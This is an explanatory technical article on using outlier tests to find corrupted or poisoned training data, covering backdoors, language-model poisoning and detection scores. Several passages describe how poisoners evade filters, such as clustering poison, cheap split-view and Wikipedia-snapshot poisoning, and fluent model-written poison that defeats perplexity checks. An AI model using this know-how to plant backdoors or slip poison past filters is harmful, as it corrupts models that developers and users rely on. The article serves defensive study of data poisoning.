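# Statistical anomaly detection for finding corrupted or poisoned training data

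## Corrupted data, poisoned data and the idea of an outlier test

Statistical anomaly detection is a family of methods for finding items that do not fit the pattern of the rest of a dataset. Banks use it to look for fraudulent payments, and factories to look for failing machines. Machine-learning developers also apply it to their training data, the examples from which a model learns. They compute an anomaly score for each example, which measures how unusual it is, and remove the highest-scoring examples before training in the hope that these include the bad ones. Statisticians call an example that is unusual by some stated measure an outlier, so this procedure is an outlier test.

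Corrupted data are training examples that are wrong for any reason, including honest mistakes. Poisoned data are examples that someone added or altered on purpose to change the trained model. Clean data are neither corrupted nor poisoned.

### Accidents and attacks

Most accidental corruption has ordinary causes. An annotator clicks the wrong label, or a thermometer jams and reports the same value for a month. A supplier might switch a column from miles to kilometres, an example from *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Duplicates are also a problem because they can make a model overfit, meaning it matches the repeated examples closely and does worse on new ones. Copies that differ by a little formatting or an abbreviation are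 harder to find than exact ones.

It can be hard to tell an accident from an attack. NSA offers a rule of thumb that gradual change in a system's performance suggests the world has drifted away from the training data, while abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attacker. The rule is unreliable because an innocent switch from miles to kilometres is also abrupt, and a patient attacker can poison the data gradually.

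*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces research on deliberate poisoning back to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. It classifies poisoning mainly by the attacker's goal.

Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy until the model is useless. In an early demonstration, researchers wrote spam messages that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. A spam filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate email as well. The crudest method is label flipping, in which the poisoner attaches wrong labels to examples, but they may have to mislabel a large share of the training set to do much damage.

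Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few inputs the poisoner has picked. This is easy for someone who controls the labels, so researchers mostly study the harder "clean-label" case, in which the poisoner supplies examples and somebody else labels them. Malware detection works this way in practice, since anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence service and antivirus engines then label it.

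A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In BadNets, the first published backdoor attack (2017), researchers pasted a small patch onto some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase that makes the model give answers it would otherwise refuse to give.

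A developer can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the poisoning lowers it. Backdoors are designed to preserve that accuracy. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in their survey of defences, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, point out that a drop could reveal the backdoor. Good accuracy figures therefore don't rule out a backdoor, which is a large part of why people want to inspect the training data directly.

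### Who can supply bad data

The web is the largest source. Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the people who compile the lists do not control what the addresses serve. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and replace the content, which security researchers call split-view poisoning. The NSA estimates that buying enough control to poison a dataset effectively would cost roughly $1,000 for many datasets, and $60 for one of them, COYO-700M. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before the snapshot to get bad text included before an editor reverts it. Industry analysts estimated that such edits could reach as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Raw web crawls are more vulnerable than either because they have no trusted curator.

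Fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model, according to Anand (2026) in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*. Those with a motive to poison data include activists and states. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that hopes to make commercial chatbots useless, and INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, as a case of state-level poisoning of AI and Wikipedia.

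Contributors are another source. Developers refine chat models on sample instructions and people's ratings of answers, which may come from large numbers of participants. Other services learn continuously from what their users send. The documented attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list all used data sent by users. In 2016, users took less than 24 hours to poison Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations, and Microsoft immediately took it offline. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, someone uploaded many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family so that detectors would misclassify it.

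Poisoning can also spread through the datasets and models that developers share. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a partly or fully trained model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Backdoors in a pre-trained model can survive fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and additional safety training. Data filtering may not catch them, because a developer who downloads a model may never see the data that created the backdoor.

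How often any of this happens is much less clear than how cheaply it could be done. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over the training process, and their list of cases is short. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from the security agencies of eight countries, states that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but its discussion of poisoning names no victims.

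### What the agencies recommend

Outlier tests are now part of official advice. The NSA and its partners want developers to run anomaly detection before training, to "identify and remove malicious or suspicious data points", and to sanitise the data again before every training or fine-tuning run. Sanitising here means filtering, sampling and normalising the data to reduce the influence of outliers and noise. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the advice to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. NCSC-NZ adds that organisations should quarantine outside data on isolated systems and scan it for poisoned data before importing it. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, the European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*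 (ETSI, 2025) treats data poisoning as a threat that conventional security measures cannot handle alone.

Most of the advice, however, concerns where data come from. Developers should record the origin of each dataset, have people sign their changes to it, and compare its cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does) with the one the publisher posted. These checks catch tampering after publication. As NCSC-NZ notes, they cannot reveal anything that went wrong earlier, so a file that was already poisoned when the publisher computed its hash will pass. An outlier test examines the content itself, so in principle it can detect these earlier problems.

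The NSA calls the filtering of web-scale training data "a best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical, for now, to prescribe exact methods. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detecting poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". NCSC-NZ advises that prevention often works better than detection.

### Unusual, wrong and harmful

Finding bad data with an outlier test is difficult partly because the test measures how unusual an example is, while developers care about other properties, such as whether its label is correct. In a hospital's collection of chest X-rays, for example, a correctly labeled image of a patient whose heart is on the right side of the chest is unusual but otherwise fine, and it is probably needed for training. An ordinary image of mild pneumonia that a radiologist mislabeled "healthy" does not stand out, because plenty of healthy lungs look much like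 that.

Finally, suppose a poisoner adds a very faint pattern to ordinary images of healthy lungs and leaves their correct labels unchanged. Each image still looks ordinary, but a model that trains on enough of them may come to treat the pattern as a sign of health. It will then classify a diseased lung as healthy if the image contains the pattern.

An example is harmful, in this sense, if training on it makes the model worse at what its developer wants. Whether it does depends on the other examples in the training data. One mislabelled X-ray among a million has almost no effect, but a few hundred that all push the model in the same direction may have a large one. Duplicates can also be harmful together even when each copy is correct, and each copy is if anything more ordinary than the average example, because it has identical neighbours.

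Some poisoned examples do look unusual. Miller and colleagues distinguish poisoned examples that are typical of their domain but have the wrong label from those that don't belong to the domain, such as a picture of a bird in a collection of vehicles. An outlier test should find the bird, but a picture of a car labeled "truck" is harder to detect.

One early method for spam filters measures harm directly. It trains the model with and without a given example, and discards the example if including it lowers accuracy. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* that this requires retraining for every example in the set, which is impractical for many applications. The method would also tend to miss backdoors, which don't lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Outlier tests use unusualness as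 a stand-in for harm, mainly because it takes little computation to measure.

### Score, threshold, removal

The common procedure is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a weather service wants to train a forecasting model on July temperatures from one town, where afternoons average 24 °C and readings typically differ from that by about 3 degrees. The service first scores each reading, for example by dividing its distance from 24 by 3. It then flags every reading that scores above a chosen threshold, in this case 3. It deletes the flagged readings or has a person look at them, and trains the model on the rest.

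If a clerk reads a Fahrenheit thermometer and types 75, the entry scores 17, and the test easily catches the error. The test also flags a true reading of 34 °C from a heatwave, which scores 3.3. The thermometer stuck at 24 all month scores zero every day, so the test misses it.

Scores used in practice are more elaborate, but the steps are the same. Some scores need only the data, so the developer can filter before training. Others come from a model trained on the suspect data, so the developer trains once, filters, and trains again from the start.

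Three rates describe how well this kind of test performs. The table uses invented numbers for a dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 of which are poisoned, so the contamination rate (usually written ε) is 1%.

| | Test flags | Test passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the test flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, 80 out of 575, or about 14%. So even though the test flags most of the poisoned examples and only 5% of the clean ones, about six out of seven flagged examples are clean. If the developer deletes all the flagged examples, 20 poisoned ones remain in the training set, and whether that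 is enough for the attack to succeed depends on the type of attack.

In practice the developer sees only the bottom row. To fill in the rest, someone must know which examples are poisoned, for instance because they planted them.

### The argument for outlier tests

People who use these tests against harmful data are relying on an argument, usually without spelling it out. It has three premises:

1. Harmful data must differ from clean data.
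2. The difference shows in a score that the defender can compute.
3. A threshold can use that score at an acceptable cost.

The first is plausible. Vassilev and colleagues describe data sanitisation as resting on the insight that poisoned samples are "typically different" from the rest. If poisoned examples followed exactly the same distribution as clean ones, labels included, they would amount to more clean data, and training on them would teach the model nothing its developer objects to. The poisoned examples must therefore differ as a group, but it does not follow that any single one is unusual. A test that scores examples one at a time needs individual poisoned examples to be unusual.

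Experiments by Paudice and colleagues gave mixed results on whether a computable score picks up the difference. They put an outlier filter in front of linear classifiers, simple models that separate two classes with a straight boundary. The filter worked well against poison that earlier researchers had optimised for maximum damage, because those attacks placed no limit on how odd a poisoned example could look, so the examples landed far from the genuine ones. Plain label flipping did less damage to an unprotected classifier but was much harder to detect, and it did more damage than the optimised attacks when the filter was in place. A filter's success against the attacks that most damage an unprotected classifier is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in use.

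The defender also needs some idea of what normal data looks like. Sometimes an older set of examples known to be clean can provide this. Miller and colleagues consider it more challenging when no such set exists and there are no timestamps or records of origin to help assemble one. The defender then has to estimate what is normal from data that may already include poisoned examples.

The harm a threshold does depends on what it removes, and a developer would want to keep both the heatwave reading and the right-sided heart. The amount of poison also matters. Vassilev and colleagues report that sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the training data and worse against stealthy attacks, which they describe as a trade-off between an attack's success and its detectability. With some filters, the developer must also specify in advance what share of the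 data is bad. Paudice and colleagues object that nobody knows this in a real application, and that a wrong guess hurts performance, especially when there is no attack.

When corruption is accidental, whether the three premises hold is an ordinary question of fact, and they may well hold. People who enter a Fahrenheit reading in a Celsius column aren't trying to evade the test, so their errors will keep standing out. The premises are less secure against a poisoner, because someone who knows or guesses how the defender scores examples can look for harmful ones that score low.

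## Scores computed on the data: distance, density, subspace and loss

Most outlier tests treat a training example as a point whose coordinates are numbers such as the word counts of an email or the pixel brightnesses of a small greyscale image. An unusual example is a point far from the others, and the scores differ mainly in how they define "far". Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, wrote five of the standard scores in one form. The defender fits a summary of the whole dataset, such as the average of each class, and scores every example against it. The defender then sets a threshold in each class that discards a chosen fraction of its examples.

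### Distance to the centre and to the neighbours

The centre-distance score of an example x is its straight-line distance from μ, the average of all examples with the same label:

centre distance = ‖x − μ‖

Scoring examples by their distance from the class average suits a class that forms one roughly round cluster. Suppose half the photographs labelled "boat" show boats by day and half show boats by night, forming two clusters. The class average then falls between the clusters, where there are no boats, and a bad example near it scores close to zero.

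The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, for some small k that the defender chooses (Koh and colleagues used 5). It ignores the overall shape of the class and assumes that clean examples lie close to others while bad ones are isolated, so it fails in different cases from scores that depend on that shape.

The example has eight points with the same label, six clean and two bad. Their average is (3, 3), so the centre distance of point G is √(5² + 4²) = 6.40. The last column uses k = 1.

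| Point | Position | Status | Centre distance | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | clean | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| B | (2, 0) | clean | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| C | (0, 2) | clean | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| D | (2, 2) | clean | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| E | (1, 1) | clean | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| F | (3, 4) | clean | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| G | (8, 7) | bad | 6.40 | 1.00 |
| H | (8, 8) | bad | 7.07 | 1.00 |

A centre-distance threshold of 5 removes only the two bad points, G and H. A nearest-neighbour threshold of 2 keeps both and removes F, which is clean. G and H have the lowest nearest-neighbour scores because each is the other's nearest neighbour.

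Raising k to 2 fixes this. The second-nearest neighbour of both G and H is F, so they score 5.83 and 6.40, while no clean point scores above 3.61. But one more bad point beside them would hide the group again. Any tight group with more than k members gets low scores, and someone who can add one example to a dataset can often add six.

The centre-distance score did well here, but by a smaller margin than it should have. The two bad points pulled the centre towards themselves, away from the clean points' average of (1.33, 1.5). Statisticians call this effect masking when it is strong enough to hide the outliers that cause it.

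A related score, the local outlier factor, divides the average density around a point's neighbours by the density around the point, so an ordinary point scores about 1 and an isolated one scores higher. This catches a point just outside a very tight cluster, even if its distance to the cluster would be unremarkable in a sparser part of the data. The score depends on a decent estimate of density, which is hard to get when the data has many dimensions and few examples.

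### Directions instead of distances

With thousands of coordinates, most of the distance between two examples may come from coordinates that have nothing to do with the label. The slab score looks only at the line that joins the centres of two classes, μ₁ and μ₂, and measures how far x lies from its own class centre μ along that line:

slab score = |(μ₁ − μ₂) · (x − μ)|

Suppose the other class in the example has its centre at (3, −7). The line between the centres is then vertical and ten units long, so the score depends only on height. G scores 40 and H scores 50, not far above the 30 of the clean points A and B. A bad point at (20, 3) would score zero, however far right it was. The score works well if bad examples do their damage by moving towards or away from the other class, but it does not detect sideways movement.

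The subspace score starts from the observation that real data rarely fill the space available to them. Imagine a table of journeys with one column in kilometres and one in miles. Each journey has two coordinates, but every correct row lies on a single line through the origin. The defender finds the few directions that account for most of the data (with a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition) and scores each example by the part those directions leave over:

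subspace score = ‖x − Px‖

where Px is the closest point to x within the main subspace. If someone types kilometres into both columns, the row (100, 100) lies about 32 units off the line and stands out. A journey of a million kilometres with the correct mileage lies exactly on the line, so it scores zero. The score assumes that clean data stay close to the subspace and bad data leave it. It says nothing about examples that are extreme but consistent.

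### Loss and random splits

A model's loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts the label. For a classifier, it is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label in the dataset. A label with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with probability 0.02 has a loss of 3.9. To use loss as an anomaly score, the defender trains a model on all the data, including the suspect examples, and discards the examples with the highest loss.

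Scoring examples by loss works if the model fits clean examples better than bad ones. But a correctly labelled rare case, like the right-sided heart among the X-rays, can have a high loss because the model has seen few like it. And a large neural network that trains for long enough will memorise wrong labels, so their loss falls to the level of the correctly labelled examples.

Isolation forest, which dates from 2008, uses no distances and no labels. It picks a coordinate at random, cuts the data at a random value between the lowest and the highest, and keeps cutting the pieces until each point is alone. It repeats this many times, usually on small random samples of the data. If h is the average number of cuts it takes to isolate x, and c is the average one would expect for a sample of that size, then

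isolation score = 2^(−h/c)

An ordinary point scores about 0.5 or less, and a clear outlier scores closer to 1. For eight points, c is about 3.4, so a point isolated after an average of two cuts scores 0.67, and one isolated after an average of five scores 0.36.

In the example above, half of all first cuts separate G and H from everything else, because the empty gap covers five-eighths of the horizontal range and three-eighths of the vertical one. One more cut then separates them from each other. Isolation forest would therefore probably catch the pair that the nearest-neighbour score missed, although isolating each member of a group of fifty would take many more cuts. It also has trouble with examples whose values are unusual only in combination. The journey of 100 kilometres and 100 miles has an ordinary value in each column, so isolating it may take many cuts when each cut uses only one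 column.

### Strays and groups

The problem with G and H is general. Koh and colleagues point out that concentrated poison tends to look normal to several of these scores at once. Its points are close to one another, so their distances to their nearest neighbours are small. With the subspace score, a large enough group can shift the main directions towards itself, which leaves its members with small residuals. With loss, the model is more likely to fit ten examples in one place than a single stray, because fitting one of them means fitting them all.

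None of this matters much for independent accidents. If a hundred clerks each make one random typing error, two of the errors seldom land close together, so each remains isolated, the kind of point these scores find. Poisoned examples come from one source with one purpose, so they usually resemble each other in some way, as they must if they are all to push the model in the same direction. Centre distance and the slab score hold up better against small groups because a few points barely move an average, but a poisoner can evade them in other ways.

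### An early test on linear classifiers

Paudice and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests of outlier removal against deliberate poisoning. The test is eight years old and now mostly of historical interest, but it shows the method in favourable conditions. They assumed the defender has a small set of trusted examples. They fitted a separate outlier detector to each class in this set, with the threshold set so that 90, 95 or 99% of the trusted examples passed, and used the detectors to filter new, untrusted data before training.

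The study compared five detectors. Three used distances to neighbours, and two of these worked on random subsamples to save time. The others were the local outlier factor and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the trusted data. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and optimised the poison for maximum damage.

One dataset was Spambase, a collection of emails described by which of 54 common terms they contain, with 200 emails for training. The other was a set of 784-pixel MNIST images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with 800 images for training. The table gives average error on fresh examples, with the filters set to pass 99% of the trusted data. Poison at 20% means that one bad example was added for every five clean ones.

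| | Spambase | MNIST, 1 against 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No poison, no filter | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| 20% poison, no filter | 19.5% | 39.1% |
| 20% poison, nearest-neighbour filter | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| 20% poison, local outlier factor | 11.1% | 7.9% |

The filter removed essentially all of the damage on Spambase and most of it on MNIST, where the error was still nearly twice that of a classifier trained on clean data. The local outlier factor was the best detector on Spambase and the worst on MNIST, which Paudice and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating density with so many coordinates. When they set it to discard 10% of trusted MNIST images instead of 1%, the error under attack rose to 15.5%. The filters did little harm when there was no attack. For example, the nearest-neighbour filter raised the MNIST error from 3.7% to 3.9%.

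Against random label flipping at a 20% poisoning rate, the filter reduced the error on Spambase only from 18.0% to 14.9%, which is a little under half of the increase that the poisoning had caused.

Paudice and colleagues did not test poison designed to pass the filter. They warn that the defence depends on the trusted set being clean. They tested nothing larger than linear classifiers trained on a few hundred examples, so the results are little evidence about neural networks or backdoors.

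### Wrong labels

Accidental label errors need separate treatment because the input itself usually looks ordinary, as with the mislabelled X-ray. Loss is the natural choice because it takes the label into account, and the best-known method for finding label errors, confident learning, is a careful refinement of it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a procedure that needs only the given labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities:

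1. Split the data into parts, train on all but one, and predict the labels of the part left out. Repeat until every example has predictions from a model that never saw its label and so could not memorise it.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If an example's probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold, count it as a suspected member of that class. If several classes qualify, take the most probable.
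4. Tabulate given labels against suspected ones and rescale the counts to match the number of examples with each label. The off-diagonal entries estimate how many leopards are labelled "jaguar", how many jaguars "leopard", and so on.
5. Remove that many examples, starting with the least plausible labels.

The thresholds correct for a model that assigns higher probabilities to some classes than to others. Suppose it gives real leopards an average probability of 0.9 of being leopards, but gives real jaguars only 0.6 of being jaguars. An image labelled "leopard" that gets 0.65 for jaguar is then suspect, because 0.65 is above the jaguar average. An image labelled "jaguar" that gets 0.7 for leopard is not suspect, because 0.7 is below the leopard average, even though the model's top prediction also disagrees with that label.

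The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so annotators mislabel leopards as jaguars at a fixed rate whatever the photograph looks like. Annotators surely make more mistakes on blurred photographs, but the assumption does reflect that some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten standard test sets and had five paid reviewers look at each flagged example. They counted a label as wrong when fewer than three of the five agreed with it. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, though the rate varied widely between datasets.

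| Test set | Estimated wrong labels | Share of flags that reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.15% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.54% | 20% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.9% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 5.85% | 26% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5.83% | 54% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.12% | 75% |

Across all ten sets, reviewers confirmed 51% of the flags on average. The false alarms included an aeroplane seen from inside its cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine, both correctly labelled but unusual. The 3.3% error rate is a lower bound because reviewers checked only the flagged examples.

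A recent audit suggests that the bound can be very loose. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every label in a benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents from litigation against American tobacco companies. They found that 11.8% of the labels in the test set were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning, run with eleven different models, gave estimates of 2.0% to 6.0%. It found 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels, and roughly half of its flags were correct. The most accurate model found the fewest bad labels. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found more, 23.5% to 38.4%, at similar precision.

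The likely reason is that the errors were systematic. Of the 3,878 pages that the review moved out of the "letter" category, 3,253 were memos. Budgets and invoices had been mislabelled as each other on a similar scale. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns to predict "letter" for memos, so its predictions match the wrong labels. Holding an example out of training helps little if the same error appears in the examples the model was trained on. About 35% of the test pages also had a near-duplicate in the training set, which may have made the errors harder to detect.

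Controlled experiments show a similar pattern. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) corrupted 20% of the labels in two image datasets and had each detector flag exactly that many examples. They either spread the wrong labels evenly over all classes or gave every mislabeled example in a class the label of one fixed partner class. A standard form of confident learning missed 9% of the evenly spread errors and 33% of the paired errors on CIFAR-10, and 14% and 63% on CIFAR-100. Plain loss at the end of training missed 13% of the evenly spread errors and 49% of the paired errors on CIFAR-100.

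The most reliable detector in the benchmark averages the model's probabilities over all of training, then compares the given label with the most probable alternative. Networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, so early predictions can reveal errors that the final model's predictions no longer show. This detector missed 6% of the paired errors on CIFAR-10 and 18% on CIFAR-100. It missed 28% of the real errors in a dataset of clothing photographs and 35% in one of food photographs. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports a newer audit that also beats confident learning when error rates differ between classes. The audit takes 14 seconds for 5,000 examples, while confident learning needs about 23 minutes of extra training.

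These tests are suited to independent errors, but accidental errors are not always independent. An annotation guide that does not clearly distinguish letters from memos can produce errors as coordinated as an attacker's. An attacker who relabelled one class as another would produce the same paired errors as those in the benchmark.

### Word frequency and perplexity

Text allows simpler scores. The first compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset that the defender trusts:

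frequency ratio of w = count of w in the suspect data / count of w in the reference data

with a minimum of 1 in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and with datasets of similar size. If a made-up trigger word appears 500 times in the suspect data and never in the reference, its ratio is 500, while "the" has a ratio near 1. The defender then flags the examples that contain high-ratio words. This assumes that poison needs unusual vocabulary and that the reference covers the same subjects as the clean data.

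In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report the frequency score's best and worst results. On a set of instructions poisoned with the invented word "BadMagick", it caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. On a poisoned set about Israeli dishes, it caught none, even with a clean version of that dataset as the reference. For their own attack, they instructed a language model to admire a target such as the United Kingdom, had it write short, ordinary answers, and removed all visible references to the target. The score flagged 4 to 5% of these answers and 3.6% of comparable clean ones, so it was close to chance. An isolation forest run on numerical summaries of the same texts did no better at stopping the attack.

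The dataset's subject also affects detection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested a keyword score on documents that a chatbot looks up while answering, not on training data, and found a 40-fold difference in detection between a general collection and one about computer security. Words that look suspicious in general text are common in writing about security.

A defender with labelled text can look for words that appear too often with one label, without needing a reference. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) does this with z-scores, which measure how far an observed share departs from chance. If half of all reviews are positive and a word occurs in 100 reviews, 95 of them positive, its z-score is (0.95 − 0.5) / √(0.25/100) = 9. Such a word could be a trigger or an ordinary term of praise such as "superb". *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction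 Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) therefore scores words and then inserts the leading candidates into negative examples to see which ones change the model's answer. Its word score ranked the planted trigger "seriously" first, at 2.71 against 2.34 for the runner-up.

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a passage. The model reads the passage word by word and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a passage of N words,

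perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p over all words)

If every word has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity can reveal poison that is less fluent than clean text, such as the gibberish produced by attacks that search for effective strings one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *MIRAGE* (2025) measured a median log-perplexity of nearly 5 for one such method and about 1 for harmless documents, so almost any threshold would separate them. A short burst of gibberish in a long, fluent passage may not raise the average enough to be noticed. To catch such cases, *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cuts each text in two and looks for an unusually large difference in perplexity between the parts.

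Perplexity does not reliably detect poison written by a language model, because such text is fluent. Documents written by the *MIRAGE* attack had perplexity indistinguishable from that of harmless ones. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), clean passages from one collection varied widely, with an average perplexity of 29 and a standard deviation of 101, while the poisoned ones clustered around 12. In a collection of financial texts, the poison was more fluent than the genuine articles. Both studies poisoned documents for a chatbot to look up, but the results on training data are similar. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) found an average perplexity of 7.8 for poisoned answers and 14.1 for harmless ones. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisons the worked reasoning that models train on, a threshold low enough to catch 15% of the poison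 also removed 18% of the clean examples, which is slightly worse than deleting examples at random.

Undisguised poison is still easy to remove. The poisoned pre-training text in *Winter Soldier* (2025) was undisguised, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every piece of it as low quality. More elaborate detectors still often miss carefully disguised poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset, then tested three anomaly detectors built for text and a language model acting as a judge. In most configurations, these methods found none of the poisoned examples.

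## Estimating what clean data look like from a contaminated sample

Most of the scores described so far compare an example with a summary of the data, and a defender without a trusted set has to compute that summary from data that may be poisoned. This is circular, because the bad examples can distort the summary the defender needs to find them. Robust statistics, a field that dates from the 1960s, offers a partial solution through methods for estimating averages and spreads when some of the data are wrong.

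### Two models of contamination

Peter Huber proposed the standard model in 1964. Each point comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution N with probability ε:

P = (1 − ε)D + εN

N is arbitrary. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) call the adversary in this model oblivious because it chooses N without looking at the sample and can only add points. They also define a stronger model, in which the adversary inspects all n clean points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. An attacker who buys expired web domains falls between the two, because they can replace existing images, but only those on domains that are for sale.

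The contamination fraction ε depends on which sample the defender analyses. In a dataset of 10,000 examples split equally into ten classes, 100 poisoned examples that all carry the same label make up 1% of the dataset but 10% of their class. For a defender who analyses each class separately, ε is therefore 10% in that class.

No method can recover the clean average exactly, even from unlimited data. If the centres of two bell curves are about ε standard deviations apart, where ε is the poisoned fraction, a poisoner can add points to each curve so that the two mixtures are identical. Nobody can then tell which curve was the clean one. This hardly matters when ε is 1%, but it matters more if the clean data may have heavy tails, because a few very distant points can contribute a lot to the average and the defender can't tell whether they belong there.

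### Masking and swamping

Suppose a company records twelve delivery times in days, and the last three are false:

8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 30, 30, 30

The company can use the same test as in the weather example, with a threshold of 3, but it has to compute the mean and standard deviation from these twelve entries. The mean is 15 and the standard deviation is about 9.1, so the false entries score only 1.6 and pass. This effect is called masking, and it comes more from the inflated standard deviation than from the shifted mean.

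A robust version of the test replaces the mean with the median, which is 10.5, and the standard deviation with the scaled median absolute deviation, or MAD. To calculate the MAD, the defender takes each value's distance from the median, finds the median of those distances (1.5) and multiplies it by 1.4826, a factor that makes the result match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

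| Reference | Centre | Spread | Score of a 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation, all twelve | 15 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| Median and scaled MAD, all twelve | 10.5 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Mean and standard deviation, nine true values | 10 | 1.2 | 16.3 |

The usual test would still have missed the false entries if they had been more extreme. If a share ε of the values sits together at one point, their scores can never exceed √((1 − ε)/ε), however far away the point is. A group that makes up a quarter of the data can score at most about 1.7, and any such group that makes up a tenth or more can score at most 3. In a small sample, a single bad value can cause the same problem. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example of five length measurements, one of which has a misplaced decimal point and reads 63.1 instead of 6.31. The wrong value scores 1.79 on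 the usual test and 1,277.5 on the robust one.

Swamping is the opposite error, in which the estimate moves so far that clean points look like outliers. If the company had eight false entries, each equal to 30, alongside its nine true values, the mean would be 19.4. The true value of 8 would then be farther from the mean than the false entries, so a defender who deleted the most distant value would delete a correct one.

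The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. For the mean and the standard deviation, one value is enough, so the breakdown point is effectively zero. For the median and the MAD it is about 50%, which is the best possible, since beyond that the bad data are the majority. Bad data can still shift an estimate that has a high breakdown point, as when the three false entries moved the median from 10 to 10.5. The median is also less precise than the mean when the data are clean and follow a bell curve.

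Masking affects loss scores as well. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the temperature and brightness of 47 stars in one cluster. Most of them lie along a rising line, but four giant stars tilt the ordinary least-squares line so far that it slopes downwards, and the giants end up no farther from it than some of the ordinary stars. Least trimmed squares, a robust method, minimises the squared errors of only the best-fitting half or three-quarters of the points, and the giants then stand out clearly. Tests that delete one example and look for a change in the result can also fail, because near-copies of that example remain and have the same effect. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) identifies cases where such masking interferes with the search for the most influential group of examples.

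### Slanted directions

With more than one coordinate, the defender also has to consider how the coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance does this:

Mahalanobis distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each coordinate and how strongly each pair of coordinates moves together. The formula measures how many standard deviations x is from μ, using the data's standard deviation in that direction.

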